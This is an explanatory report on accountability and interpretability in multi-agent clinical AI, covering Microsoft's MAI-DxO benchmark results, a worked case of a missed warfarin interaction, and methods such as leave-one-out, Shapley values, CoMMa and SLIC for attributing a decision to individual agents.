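# Accountability and interpretability of agent-based AI decisions in clinical care

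## What are agent-based clinical AI systems, and what does accountability for their decisions require?

Agent-based clinical AI systems use one or more AI agents to gather and analyze information about a patient, then suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or, in some designs, take an action such as ordering a test. An agent is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that developers have set up to pursue a goal over several steps, usually with tools, instructions and a role. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or results to produce one output.

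Medicine's ways of dealing with a doctor's mistake or a faulty device do not fit very well when several AI agents assemble a recommendation from one another's messages. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found accountability and liability among the leading concerns, along with safety, bias and privacy.

### How an agent differs from a risk score and a chatbot

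A risk score takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, such as the chance that a patient on a ward will deteriorate within a day. Its developers choose the inputs, the outcome and the setting in advance, and a hospital can check the score against what later happened to its patients. A doctor can ask a chatbot anything, but a basic chatbot only answers from the text it is given and takes no further action.

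An agent runs in a loop, so the result of one step determines the next. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified systems by how developers had built them, regardless of how capable the underlying model was. It counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: intermediate results that steer later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory that carries over from step to step, or several roles with delegated responsibilities. Putting a medical question to a general-purpose language model did not qualify. Li and colleagues applied a similar test, and only 12 of their 58 sources passed it. Another 24 covered related tools such as chatbots and robots, and 22 covered policy, law or ethics. Much of the writing about medical agents therefore rests on evidence from other kinds of software.

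The loop changes what a hospital has to check. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, point out that what is evaluated may now be a whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions, rather than one model with one output.

Developers arrange that sequence in a few typical ways, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with research systems. The simplest layout uses a single agent, as in MedRAX, which plans its work on chest X-rays and calls separate programs to classify or outline abnormalities. In CARE-AD, several specialised agents, each working in its own field, read years of clinical notes for signs of conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, and the system pools their findings into one risk assessment. In pathology, where one slide can produce an image of billions of pixels, PathChat+ and CPathAgent use a supervising agent that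 scans the slide at low resolution and sends other agents to examine particular regions more closely. Other developers simulate a discussion among clinicians. Some add a safeguard, as in TrustEHRAgent, which queries health records, estimates its confidence in an answer and abstains when the answer is too uncertain.

### One case through a multi-agent system

Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with fever and pain when urinating. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. The hospital runs a system of four agents. One, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others and combines their results. It gives the woman's notes to a records agent, her blood and urine results to a laboratory agent, and the choice of treatment to an agent that can look up guidelines and drug interactions. All four may run on the same underlying language model, called the backbone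 model, in which case they differ only in their instructions, their tools and the information they receive.

The records agent returns a half-page history with a list of medicines taken from a discharge letter that predates the patient's warfarin prescription. The laboratory agent correctly reports a urinary infection. The treatment agent proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, checks it against the list and finds no interaction. The result is correct for that list, but the list omits warfarin, and this antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. The orchestrator merges the three reports into one paragraph, and the physician reads that the patient has a urinary infection, that the antibiotic is suitable and that there are no known interactions.

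That paragraph looks correct, and the three reports behind it are consistent with each other. The mistake is visible only in the trace, the stored record of the run's prompts, messages, tool calls, results and approvals. Anyone who opened the trace would find the discharge letter and its date, but a busy physician will probably not open it before the first dose.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The best-known real system of this kind is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. Microsoft calls the whole system an "orchestrator", a term most of the field uses only for the coordinating agent. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single language model plays all five doctors on a panel.

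Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions, with a probability for each, and revises it after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between the leading candidates. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship pushes for cheaper tests when they would be equally informative, and Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel questions the patient, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis. If it asks questions or orders tests, it receives the answers and begins another round. In the most expensive version, several such panels work on the case independently and a further panel selects the final diagnosis.

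To test the system, Microsoft's researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive diagnostic tests. The player, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of four or more counts as correct. In the 2025 study, Microsoft's in-house physicians also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five.

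*Science* published the current results on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced them the same day. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version Microsoft tuned for cost scored 81% on the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems in the comparison.

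These are large differences, but all the cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone. In practice a generalist would refer many of the journal cases to a specialist or a team, and the study included no specialist teams. The journal cases also include no healthy patients or harmless complaints, as Nori and colleagues acknowledged, so they cannot be used to measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and the gap on them was 33 percentage points, compared with 47 on the journal cases.

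It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the panel. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's o3 model, working alone with a minimal prompt, solved 78.6% of the journal cases. The standard panel raised that to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and cut the average cost of a case from $7,850 to $4,735. Accuracy improved more with weaker backbone models, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

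One case shows how it did so. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The o3 model alone focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin inside the hospital, the panel asked about hand sanitizer, and the patient admitted to drinking it. The panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795. After manually reviewing the transcripts, Nori and colleagues credit such results to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger. That is plausible, but a stricter test would rerun the same case without one of those roles and compare the results.

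### What hospitals use and what researchers have tested

Predictive models are more established in clinical AI than agents are. Baydili and colleagues describe how these models are used to predict disease risk, prognosis and treatment response, and randomised studies have already measured how some machine-learning tools affect care. In a survey of 223 studies, Xu and colleagues found that research on agents remains largely in benchmarks and controlled settings, and that clinical adoption is more limited than in many other fields. In a short review, Ardic (2026) similarly concluded that most of the evidence consists of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks. Prospective evaluation in routine care, where researchers follow patients as they arrive, is still relatively rare.

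Reviews lag behind practice, however. Xu and colleagues last searched in October 2025, and Li and colleagues, who published in November 2026, searched only up to June 2025. Hospitals may have since introduced systems that neither review could include.

Much of the strongest evidence comes from tests on stored cases. A typical example is DeepRare, an agent-based system for rare diseases. According to LabMedica's *AI model outperforms clinicians in rare disease detection*, its developers ran it on 6,401 past cases with known outcomes, then compared it with five experienced doctors on 163 difficult ones. On the difficult cases, its first guess was right 64.4% of the time, against 54.6% for the doctors. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* applies a similar method to a broader task. Its researchers compared the decisions of an agent called MIRA with de-identified hospital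 records from the MIMIC-IV archive, covering diagnosis, tests from the first 24 hours, procedures and medication. They also gave the cases to ten physicians, whose experience ranged from none beyond the licensing examination to 15 years.

A stored case contains results only for the tests that someone ordered, so when an agent asks for a different one, the researchers must either refuse or make up a result. Nori and colleagues found that refusing with "Not Available" revealed which lines of inquiry would not lead to the diagnosis, so they had the Gatekeeper invent results that matched the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. Inventing results makes the benchmark fairer, but the system then bases its diagnosis partly on findings that another language model made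 up.

For its next study, Microsoft will work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. Researchers will test how well MAI-DxO can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms, Lapid (2026) reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system directly, while physicians assess them independently. Microsoft has given no start date.

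### Interpretability, attribution, accountability and liability

Once real patients are involved, someone has to answer for the result, and four ideas are often confused. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a system got from the patient's data to its output. Attribution assigns each agent a share in the result, or identifies the agent and step where an error began. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision, answer for it and correct it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Li and colleagues, for example, treat transparency as a separate theme but code accountability and liability as one.

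The case of the woman on warfarin shows that a decision can be interpretable without being traceable or accountable. The system could print its full reasoning, from the urine result to the choice of antibiotic and the list of medicines it assumed, and a nurse could spot the missing warfarin before the first dose. Everyone would be able to follow the recommendation and see what was wrong with it. But if the hospital had stored none of the messages between the agents and had given nobody the job of investigating, nobody could tell which agent lost the warfarin, and nobody would be responsible for finding out. There would also be no injury to compensate, because the nurse caught the error in time.

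Suppose now that the hospital keeps the trace, but the system doesn't show its reasoning. Within minutes, an engineer can attribute the error to the step where the records agent opened the old discharge letter. But no one can tell why the model used that letter instead of the current prescriptions, and neither the hospital nor the vendor has named anyone who must act on the finding.

Someone can be accountable for a clinical AI system's decision even when the decision can't be explained and nobody is legally liable for it. Suppose a nurse catches a system's mistaken antibiotic recommendation before it harms the patient. The system gave no reasons and kept no record of what its individual agents did, and because the nurse caught the error, nobody owes the patient money. A medical director is still accountable, because written policy makes her answerable for the system. She tells the patient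 what nearly happened, suspends the software and, once it is back in use, has a pharmacist check every antibiotic it recommends.

If the nurse misses it and the patient bleeds, a court may order the manufacturer to pay under strict liability, which requires proof that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. The insurer's payment compensates the patient, but it isn't accountability in the sense used here, because nobody at the company or the hospital has to explain anything to her and the software may go on reading old discharge letters.

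A person or an institution must be accountable for an agent's decisions, because an agent cannot lose a licence or pay compensation. Someone must hold that responsibility before anything goes wrong, but when several suppliers provide the agents, everyone can easily assume that someone else holds it. The physician relied on the interaction check, and the hospital relied on the vendor. The vendor can point to the outdated letter in the hospital's files, and the company that trained the backbone model never saw the patient. Li and colleagues call this a diffusion of responsibility among clinicians, institutions, developers and AI systems. Their proposed remedy, which still needs prospective evaluation, includes an explicit allocation of responsibility, documentation that an auditor can follow, and human oversight with a route for escalation.

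In practice, whoever holds the duty also needs a preserved trace and the authority to change or stop the system. Attribution is most useful at this point. If a medical director knows only that the recommendation was wrong, they must either withdraw the whole system or leave it running. Knowing that the records agent read the wrong document lets them have that step repaired.

Full interpretability is arguably less essential. Doctors take responsibility for prescribing drugs whose mechanisms pharmacologists only partly understand, and they can do so because trials have shown how the drugs affect patients. A hospital could take responsibility for an opaque multi-agent system in a similar way, but it would need trials of similar quality, and so far there are few.

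## How is each agent's contribution to a decision measured?

Researchers usually measure an agent's contribution by running the system with and without the agent and comparing the results, as suggested above for MAI-DxO. The agent's score depends on what they mean by "without the agent" and "results", since both can be defined in several ways.

### The choices behind a contribution score

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as players in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Scoring an agent then requires choosing what result to measure, which groups of agents to compare, and what to do to the agent being scored.

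The result can be anything expressed as a number, such as diagnostic accuracy, the cost of tests or the share of prescriptions that are safe. The records agent contributed a great deal to the unsafe prescription for the woman on warfarin but almost nothing to her diagnosis, because the urine and blood results were enough to identify the infection. A hospital that scored its agents on diagnosis alone would miss the records agent's effect on the prescription.

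Lu and colleagues average the result over many tasks and several runs, because a language model can answer the same question differently between runs. This average describes what an agent usually adds. To score an agent's contribution to one patient's care, a researcher would have to rerun that patient's case many times and count how often it ended well.

A coalition is a subset of the agents, run without the others. The comparison that takes the least computation is between the full team and the team without one agent. More thorough methods also test that agent in smaller coalitions, which shows what it adds when some of the others are missing too.

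Researchers have four main ways of intervening on an agent, and each answers a different practical question. One is to remove the agent, which shows how much the system depends on having that role at all. Without the records agent, for example, the treatment agent would have no list of medicines to check. Removal works badly for an orchestrator, because the system may not run without one. Some researchers assign a score of zero when the system cannot run, but Lu and colleagues point out that this mixes up what the agent contributes to the task with its role in keeping the software working.

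Researchers can also keep the agent's role but change its backbone model. A different model might have noticed the date on the discharge letter, and the score would show how much depends on the choice of model. Or they can change the agent's prompt, for example by adding an instruction to prefer current prescriptions to old letters. That measures how much a better prompt would help, which a hospital needs to know if it plans to repair the agent.

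The method that takes the least computation is to have a language-model judge read the trace and estimate what would have happened without the agent, so the system doesn't have to be rerun. The resulting score is a guess about a run that never happened, and experiments by Lu and colleagues show that scores change with the method used.

A researcher who reruns the system without one agent must decide where the rerun starts and what replaces that agent. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose replaying the recorded run unchanged until the missing agent's first turn. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, with the random settings held constant, and a fixed stand-in takes the missing agent's turns. The stand-in may do nothing, or it may be a reference model that stays the same in every comparison. This keeps the two runs as similar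 as possible, but the proposal is theoretical, and they left testing it for later work.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out is the simpler of the two standard scores. For an agent *i*, it is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here *N* is the full set of agents, and *v* is the result that a given coalition achieves, such as its accuracy. The backslash means "without", so the second term is the accuracy of the full team minus agent *i*. A positive score means that the system does better with the agent. (Lu and colleagues reverse the sign, so in their work a positive score means that the intervention helped.)

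The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an agent's contribution over many coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here, *φᵢ* is agent *i*'s score, *n* is the number of agents, and *S* is a coalition that does not include agent *i*. The large sigma means adding up the terms for every such coalition, including the empty one. The square brackets contain the agent's marginal contribution, which is the result after it joins *S* minus the result before. The fraction is a weight, in which |*S*| is the number of agents in *S* and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

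If *n* agents join a team one at a time, they can do so in *n*! orders. The weight is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before agent *i*. The Shapley value is therefore agent *i*'s average marginal contribution over all *n*! orders.

Researchers like this average because it divides the gain in a way most people would call fair. Yang and colleagues list three of its properties: the scores add up to the total gain, agents that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score, and an agent that never changes the result gets zero. A fourth property is that if the result is the sum of two separate measures, an agent's score is the sum of its scores on each. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. An agent's score is negative when, on average, the system does worse with the agent than without it.

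Two variants account for how a system is organised. The Owen value is for agents that come in groups, such as a radiology team and a laboratory team. It averages over the orders in which the groups could join and the orders in which agents could join within each group. The Myerson value gives credit for cooperation only when the agents in a coalition can exchange messages, either directly or through other members.

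### A worked example

A hypothetical system must decide whether breathless patients have pneumonia or heart failure, in a group where the two are equally common. With no agents, it guesses, so its accuracy is 0.50. An imaging agent reads the chest X-ray, a laboratory agent reads the blood tests, and a history agent reads the old notes.

In this invented example, the imaging and laboratory agents each reach 0.70 alone. Together they still reach only 0.70, because the X-ray and the blood tests carry the same information. The history agent alone stays at 0.50, but it helps the system interpret a test result, for instance by showing that an abnormality is years old. History combined with either or both of the other agents therefore reaches 0.80.

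Leave-one-out compares the full three-agent team's accuracy, 0.80, with its accuracy after one agent is removed. Removing either imaging or laboratory alone leaves accuracy at 0.80, so each scores 0. Removing history lowers accuracy to 0.70, so history scores 0.10 and appears to be the only agent that matters.

The Shapley value is based on all six orders in which the three agents can join. The table shows how much accuracy each agent adds when it joins.

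| Order of joining | Imaging adds | Laboratory adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, laboratory, history | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Imaging, history, laboratory | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Laboratory, imaging, history | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Laboratory, history, imaging | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| History, imaging, laboratory | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| History, laboratory, imaging | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.067 |

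The formula gives the same answer. For imaging, the weight is 1/3 for joining an empty team, 1/6 for joining laboratory alone, 1/6 for joining history alone and 1/3 for joining both:

$$\phi_{\text{imaging}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) \approx 0.117$$

The three Shapley scores add up to 0.30, which is the full team's gain over guessing. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.10, which leaves two thirds of the gain unattributed to any agent.

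The ranking reverses because imaging and laboratory are redundant. Leave-one-out removes one while the other remains, so each appears useless. A hospital that relied on these scores might switch off both, and accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which imaging is added before laboratory and contributes 0.20 or 0.30, so imaging scores higher. History contributes nothing when added first and never more than 0.10, so it ranks last.

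This kind of redundancy also occurs in working systems. Lu and colleagues studied one team of five agents for office tasks, two of which had identical roles in customer records and email. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, while the Shapley value captured what they added to smaller groups of agents.

Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. If a hospital wants to save money by switching off one agent, leave-one-out shows that it can drop either the imaging or the laboratory agent without losing accuracy. If it wants to know which agents its accuracy depends on, the Shapley value is more useful, although it averages over teams that no hospital would run, such as the history agent alone.

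Both scores also depend on which other agents are on the team. If the hospital permanently removes the laboratory agent, the imaging agent's Shapley value rises from 0.117 to 0.25, even though that agent works exactly as before. A contribution score should therefore never serve as a general rating of an agent.

### What the scores cost

Leave-one-out requires *n* + 1 versions of the system, which are the full team and the team without each agent in turn. An exact Shapley value requires a version for every combination of one or more agents, or 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Leave-one-out therefore needs 4 versions for three agents, 6 for five, and 11 for ten, while exact Shapley values need 7, 31, and 1,023. The researcher has to run each version on many cases, usually more than once.

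Lu and colleagues recorded what this cost for teams of four to six agents on four non-medical benchmarks, scoring the agents on 100 tasks from each. The table gives the cost of one round in US dollars, summed over four ways of connecting the agents.

| Benchmark | Leave-one-out, by removal | Shapley, by removal | Shapley, with a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft (crafting tasks in a game) | 213 | 705 | 27 |
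| WorkBench (office tasks) | 44 | 145 | 15 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in documents) | 1,857 | 4,165 | 22 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 625 | 1,354 | 23 |

A hospital could run most of these calculations for an occasional audit of a small team, but could hardly repeat them for every patient. For a larger team, exact Shapley values would be impractical to compute. Researchers can estimate them from a random sample of coalitions, which takes less computation but adds some error. They can also avoid most reruns by designing the system to output each agent's weight as it runs, or by calculating the scores from a single recorded run.

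### CoMMa: attribution as part of the system

CoMMa (Contribution-Aware Medical Multi-Agents) is a research system for decisions about cancer care. In *CoMMa*, Wu, Oh and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in most medical multi-agent systems, which is that every agent reads the whole patient record. If the agents labelled "radiologist" and "oncologist" both have the scan report, removing the radiologist does not remove the scan, so nobody can tell which evidence the decision depended on.

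CoMMa gives each agent a separate part of the patient's record. For patients with liver cancer, one agent gets the MRI findings. Another gets the number of tumours in each category used by the US organ transplant network. A third gets scores for liver function and general fitness, and a fourth gets the laboratory results.

Each of these agents passes its text through a language model and, instead of generating a written response, takes the model's internal numerical summary of the text, called an embedding. A small trained network turns the embedding into eight numbers, one for each possible treatment. The same text always produces the same numbers, so random variation between runs does not affect the comparison of agents. The design takes about 1.1 seconds per patient, compared with 79 seconds for a system in which agents talk to each other.

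CoMMa then scores each treatment by multiplying each agent's number for that treatment by a weight and adding up the products. It learns a separate weight for each pairing of agent and treatment, so laboratory results can count for more in the score for surgery than in the score for chemotherapy. A clinician would read these weights as each agent's contribution.

During training, the system adjusts its weights to meet three goals. The first is to predict the tumour board's actual recommendation. The second is to increase the weight of agents with an above-average leave-one-out score, which is the rise in prediction error when an agent is missing. The third is to bring the weights closer to Shapley values estimated from random coalitions, and it counts ten times as much as the second.

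The Shapley targets used in training depart from the standard definition by counting an agent's contribution to a coalition as zero, rather than negative, when the agent makes that coalition's prediction worse. CoMMa's weights can therefore show that an agent is unimportant, but they cannot show that it does harm, which an investigator would often be looking for.

The main test used records of 116 patients whose cases went to the liver tumour board at Massachusetts General Hospital between August 2017 and August 2019. Wu and colleagues trained the system on 75% of the patients and tested it on the rest. For each of eight treatments, including surgery, transplant, chemotherapy and palliative care, the system predicted whether the board had recommended it. The study did not measure whether patients did well on the treatment.

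CoMMa made the right prediction 83.1% of the time. CatBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that used the same information in table form, reached 79.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 78.4% with all the training cases in its prompt, and multi-agent systems in which GPT-4.1 played several clinicians scored between 71.7% and 74.0%.

These percentages overstate how well every system in the comparison performs. If the board recommended a single treatment for a patient, a program that always answered "no" would be right on seven of the eight questions, or 87.5%. A better measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, which here is the chance that the system ranks a patient who received a given recommendation above one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. CoMMa scored 0.750, moderately higher than CatBoost's 0.697.

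The role-playing systems were also at a disadvantage because nobody had trained them on the board's past decisions. When Wu and colleagues added a trained prediction step to three such systems, the gap narrowed. With Llama as the backbone model, CoMMa then scored 79.5% and the best competitor 78.0%. With Qwen or Gemma, CoMMa led by less than one percentage point.

Wu and colleagues also built the system up piece by piece, to see what each part added:

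| Version | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, using embeddings | 82.6% | 0.714 |
| Five agents with separate evidence | 82.7% | 0.730 |
| The same, with learned weights | 82.6% | 0.717 |
| Full CoMMa, with contribution training | 83.1% | 0.750 |

A single agent without attribution achieved nearly all the accuracy. The test group had about 29 patients and about 232 yes-or-no predictions, so the final half a percentage point of accuracy amounts to roughly one prediction. The improvement in AUC is more convincing. Learned weights alone lowered AUC, but training them towards Shapley targets more than made up the loss. Attribution therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy, and may improve it slightly.

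The evidence that the weights are clinically meaningful is much weaker. Wu and colleagues show that the weights move closer to the Shapley estimates during training, but this is expected because the training procedure penalises any distance between the two. Their only other evidence is a few example cases that compare CoMMa's output with the written answers of other systems. A stronger test would be to ask oncologists, before they see the weights, which kinds of evidence matter most for each treatment, and then compare their answers with the weights. Another would be to change a patient's laboratory results and check whether the recommendation moves as much as the laboratory agent's weight implies.

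CoMMa's design is another reason to interpret the agents' weights cautiously. Alongside the four specialised agents, CoMMa has one that reads all four parts of the record together, and a final network combines its output with theirs. A laboratory result can therefore affect the recommendation through this extra agent even when the laboratory agent's weight is low.

### Scoring a single recorded run

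Rerunning a system without one agent also changes what the other agents write, so the researcher studies a different conversation from the one that produced the decision. CoMMa avoids this problem because its agents exchange no messages, but agents in most clinical multi-agent systems do. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) computes scores from the original run alone.

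The SLIC method needs a trace and a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. A language model finds the statements in the output that earn points and follows each one back through the messages to the statements that support it. The resulting map shows which agent produced each link. SLIC then works out which sets of agents would have been enough to support each statement, discards any set with unnecessary members, and divides the points among the agents using the Shapley rule.

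Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a 72-year-old patient who weighs 50 kg and has severe chest pain. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms from a conversation. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and notes that such a light patient needs half the usual dose of a blood thinner. Agent C diagnoses the heart attack directly from the conversation. Agent D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

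Either A and B together or C alone can supply the diagnosis. These three can join in six orders. C completes the diagnosis in four of them and A and B in one each, so C gets 6.67 points and A and B get 1.67 each. The prescription needs A, B and D, which get 6.67 points each. C gets nothing for the prescription because A and B are needed for the dose anyway, and together they already supply the diagnosis. A and B therefore total 8.33 points each, and C and D total 6.67 each.

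Jiang and colleagues checked the method against exact Shapley values on 50 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical questions with scoring rubrics. Three agents each worked on a separate part of the question, and the system merged their answers. The researchers scored all seven possible coalitions of agents to get the exact values, then compared the resulting rankings with those from methods that need less computation. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship.

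| Method | Agreement with exact Shapley ranking | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Language-model judge that estimates shares directly | 0.479 | 13.7 |

SLIC came much closer than the other two and used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact method. When the researchers duplicated every agent, leave-one-out's agreement fell to zero, for the same reason that imaging and laboratory scored zero in the worked example.

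However, this was an easy test. Jiang and colleagues used three agents that never exchanged messages because their theory predicts that the two kinds of score should match in that setup. With four agents, agreement fell to 0.665. The researchers also excluded rubric points on which the scoring model contradicted itself. For 22% of a sample of 206 points, the model's three votes on the same answers were split for at least one coalition.

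Some of SLIC's mistakes would matter in an investigation. In one case, two agents correctly named leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection, as the cause of a patient's skin ulcers. SLIC gave only one of them credit, because the rubric required a possible diagnosis and the other agent had stated it as certain. In another, none of the three agents clearly advised against a cannabinoid patch, but SLIC put the whole penalty on the one that had called the patch a last resort. Jiang and colleagues warn that people could mistake these scores for definitive measures of responsibility, and describe the method as a diagnostic tool that needs human review.

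SLIC also has difficulty with omissions, because it divides up only the rubric points that the output triggers. In the warfarin case, the paragraph that reached the physician did not mention the drug. If the rubric awarded points for mentioning it, no agent would receive those points, and none would be blamed for the omission. The rubric would need a penalty for missing the interaction, but when SLIC divides up penalties, it is prone to confuse the agents that caused a violation with those that avoided it.

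The individual links in the map are more reliable than these cases might suggest. For 160 links, Jiang and colleagues deleted the supporting statements and ran the agent again. The supported statement appeared in 96% of runs with the original text and in 2% after the deletion, and 149 of the 160 links passed the test. But the map depends on which language model is used to produce it. Replacing that model left the ranking of agents much the same, but in the worst case the two maps shared only about 6% of their links. For example, one model might record a bleeding risk and the resulting change of dose as a single step, and another might record them as two. An investigator could therefore have some confidence in which agent mattered most, but less in the exact path from the evidence to the decision.

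Jiang and colleagues then tested SLIC on agents that pass messages. They corrupted one agent at a time and measured how far the final score fell. In a medical safety task with five agents, the ranking by damage correlated well with SLIC's ranking (0.87), although five agents is a small sample. The two rankings disagreed in a system where the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work. That agent received a low SLIC score because it added no new medical content, yet corrupting it greatly reduced the quality of the answer. The orchestrator in the warfarin case is in the same position because it adds no facts of its own but writes the only paragraph the physician reads.

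## What can attribution to individual agents not show?

Two sound measurements of the same agent can conflict, as they did for the agent that merged the others' work in the SLIC experiments. Lu and colleagues studied such conflicts more systematically. They ran teams of OpenAI GPT-5.4 agents on their four non-medical benchmarks and connected each team in four ways: no messages between agents, messages among all agents, an orchestrator, and an orchestrator plus direct messages. They scored every agent several times, using a different intervention each time.

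### Different interventions, different rankings

In every team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator appeared to be the most important agent when tested by removal. Its Shapley score corresponded to a loss of 16 to 34 percentage points in task success. When Lu and colleagues kept the role but switched its backbone model to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the effect ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. The high removal score therefore mostly reflected the teams' need for an orchestrator rather than the particular model in that role.

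In the programming team, removing an agent and improving its prompt also had very different effects. Only one agent could write code, and removing it lowered performance by more than 60 points in the layouts without an orchestrator. Improving its prompt raised performance by only 2 or 3 points. A developer who used removal scores to decide which prompt to improve could therefore choose the wrong one. Across the benchmarks, the average success rate was 44.2% after improving the one prompt that removal scores ranked first, and 48.0% when the prompt was chosen by leave-one-out scores for prompt changes.

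An easier method is to ask a language-model judge to imagine how the team would have done without the agent, but this did poorly. On PlanCraft, the crafting game, the judges' predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30 to 52% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In most of the errors, the judge predicted that a reduced team would succeed when it actually failed. This may be because the judge has already seen the missing agent's work and cannot properly set it aside. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues also tried a detailed rubric, a majority vote over three judgements, and a round of self-criticism, but none helped consistently. This matters for hospitals because the easiest way to investigate an error is to ask a chatbot whether it would have happened without the records agent.

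Leave-one-out did much better. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, depending on the intervention, and took less than half the computation. The exception was the office team with two identical agents, where the correlation for the removal intervention fell to 0.50 in one layout and 0.10 in another. The same problem could arise in hospitals, because some clinical systems are deliberately redundant. One version of MAI-DxO, for example, runs several panels on the same case.

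### The audit of MDTeamGPT

Lu and colleagues also audited one medical system, MDTeamGPT, which simulates a hospital's multidisciplinary meeting. A triage agent acting as a primary care doctor chooses the specialists. The specialist agents discuss the case for up to six rounds while a lead physician agent sorts their opinions into agreements and conflicts. A safety reviewer agent checks the final recommendation, and a chain-of-thought reviewer agent extracts each doctor agent's reasoning and stores it for later cases. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini.

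The researchers switched one agent at a time to a different model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, and calculated leave-one-out scores for diagnostic accuracy and ethics. They tested diagnostic accuracy on 100 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and ethics on 200 questions from MedEthicsQA. Half of the ethics questions were multiple-choice. The other half were open questions, which a language model marked.

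Lu and colleagues report a "near-complete reversal" of the agents' ranking between diagnostic accuracy and the ethics score. Switching the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain of any agent. The safety reviewer was an exception, since switching its model lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08. They then switched the models of the specialists, the triage agent and the chain-of-thought reviewer together, because the original models seemed to lower the ethics score while adding little to diagnosis. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy held steady. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points and slightly reduced accuracy.

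These effects are small. On 100 questions, a change of 0.010 is one question, and the specialists ran at a fairly high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), so one answer could easily change from run to run. If most of the accuracy differences are that small, the agents' ranking on accuracy is largely luck, and it is hard to say that the ethics ranking reverses it. The ethics effects are larger, at roughly 16 questions for the safety reviewer. But switching three agents gained 4 points, less than the 6 points from switching the specialists alone, so either the effects are not additive or noise accounts for part of them. Lu and colleagues also list only one set of ethics questions, and may have tested the improvement on the same questions they used to choose the agents.

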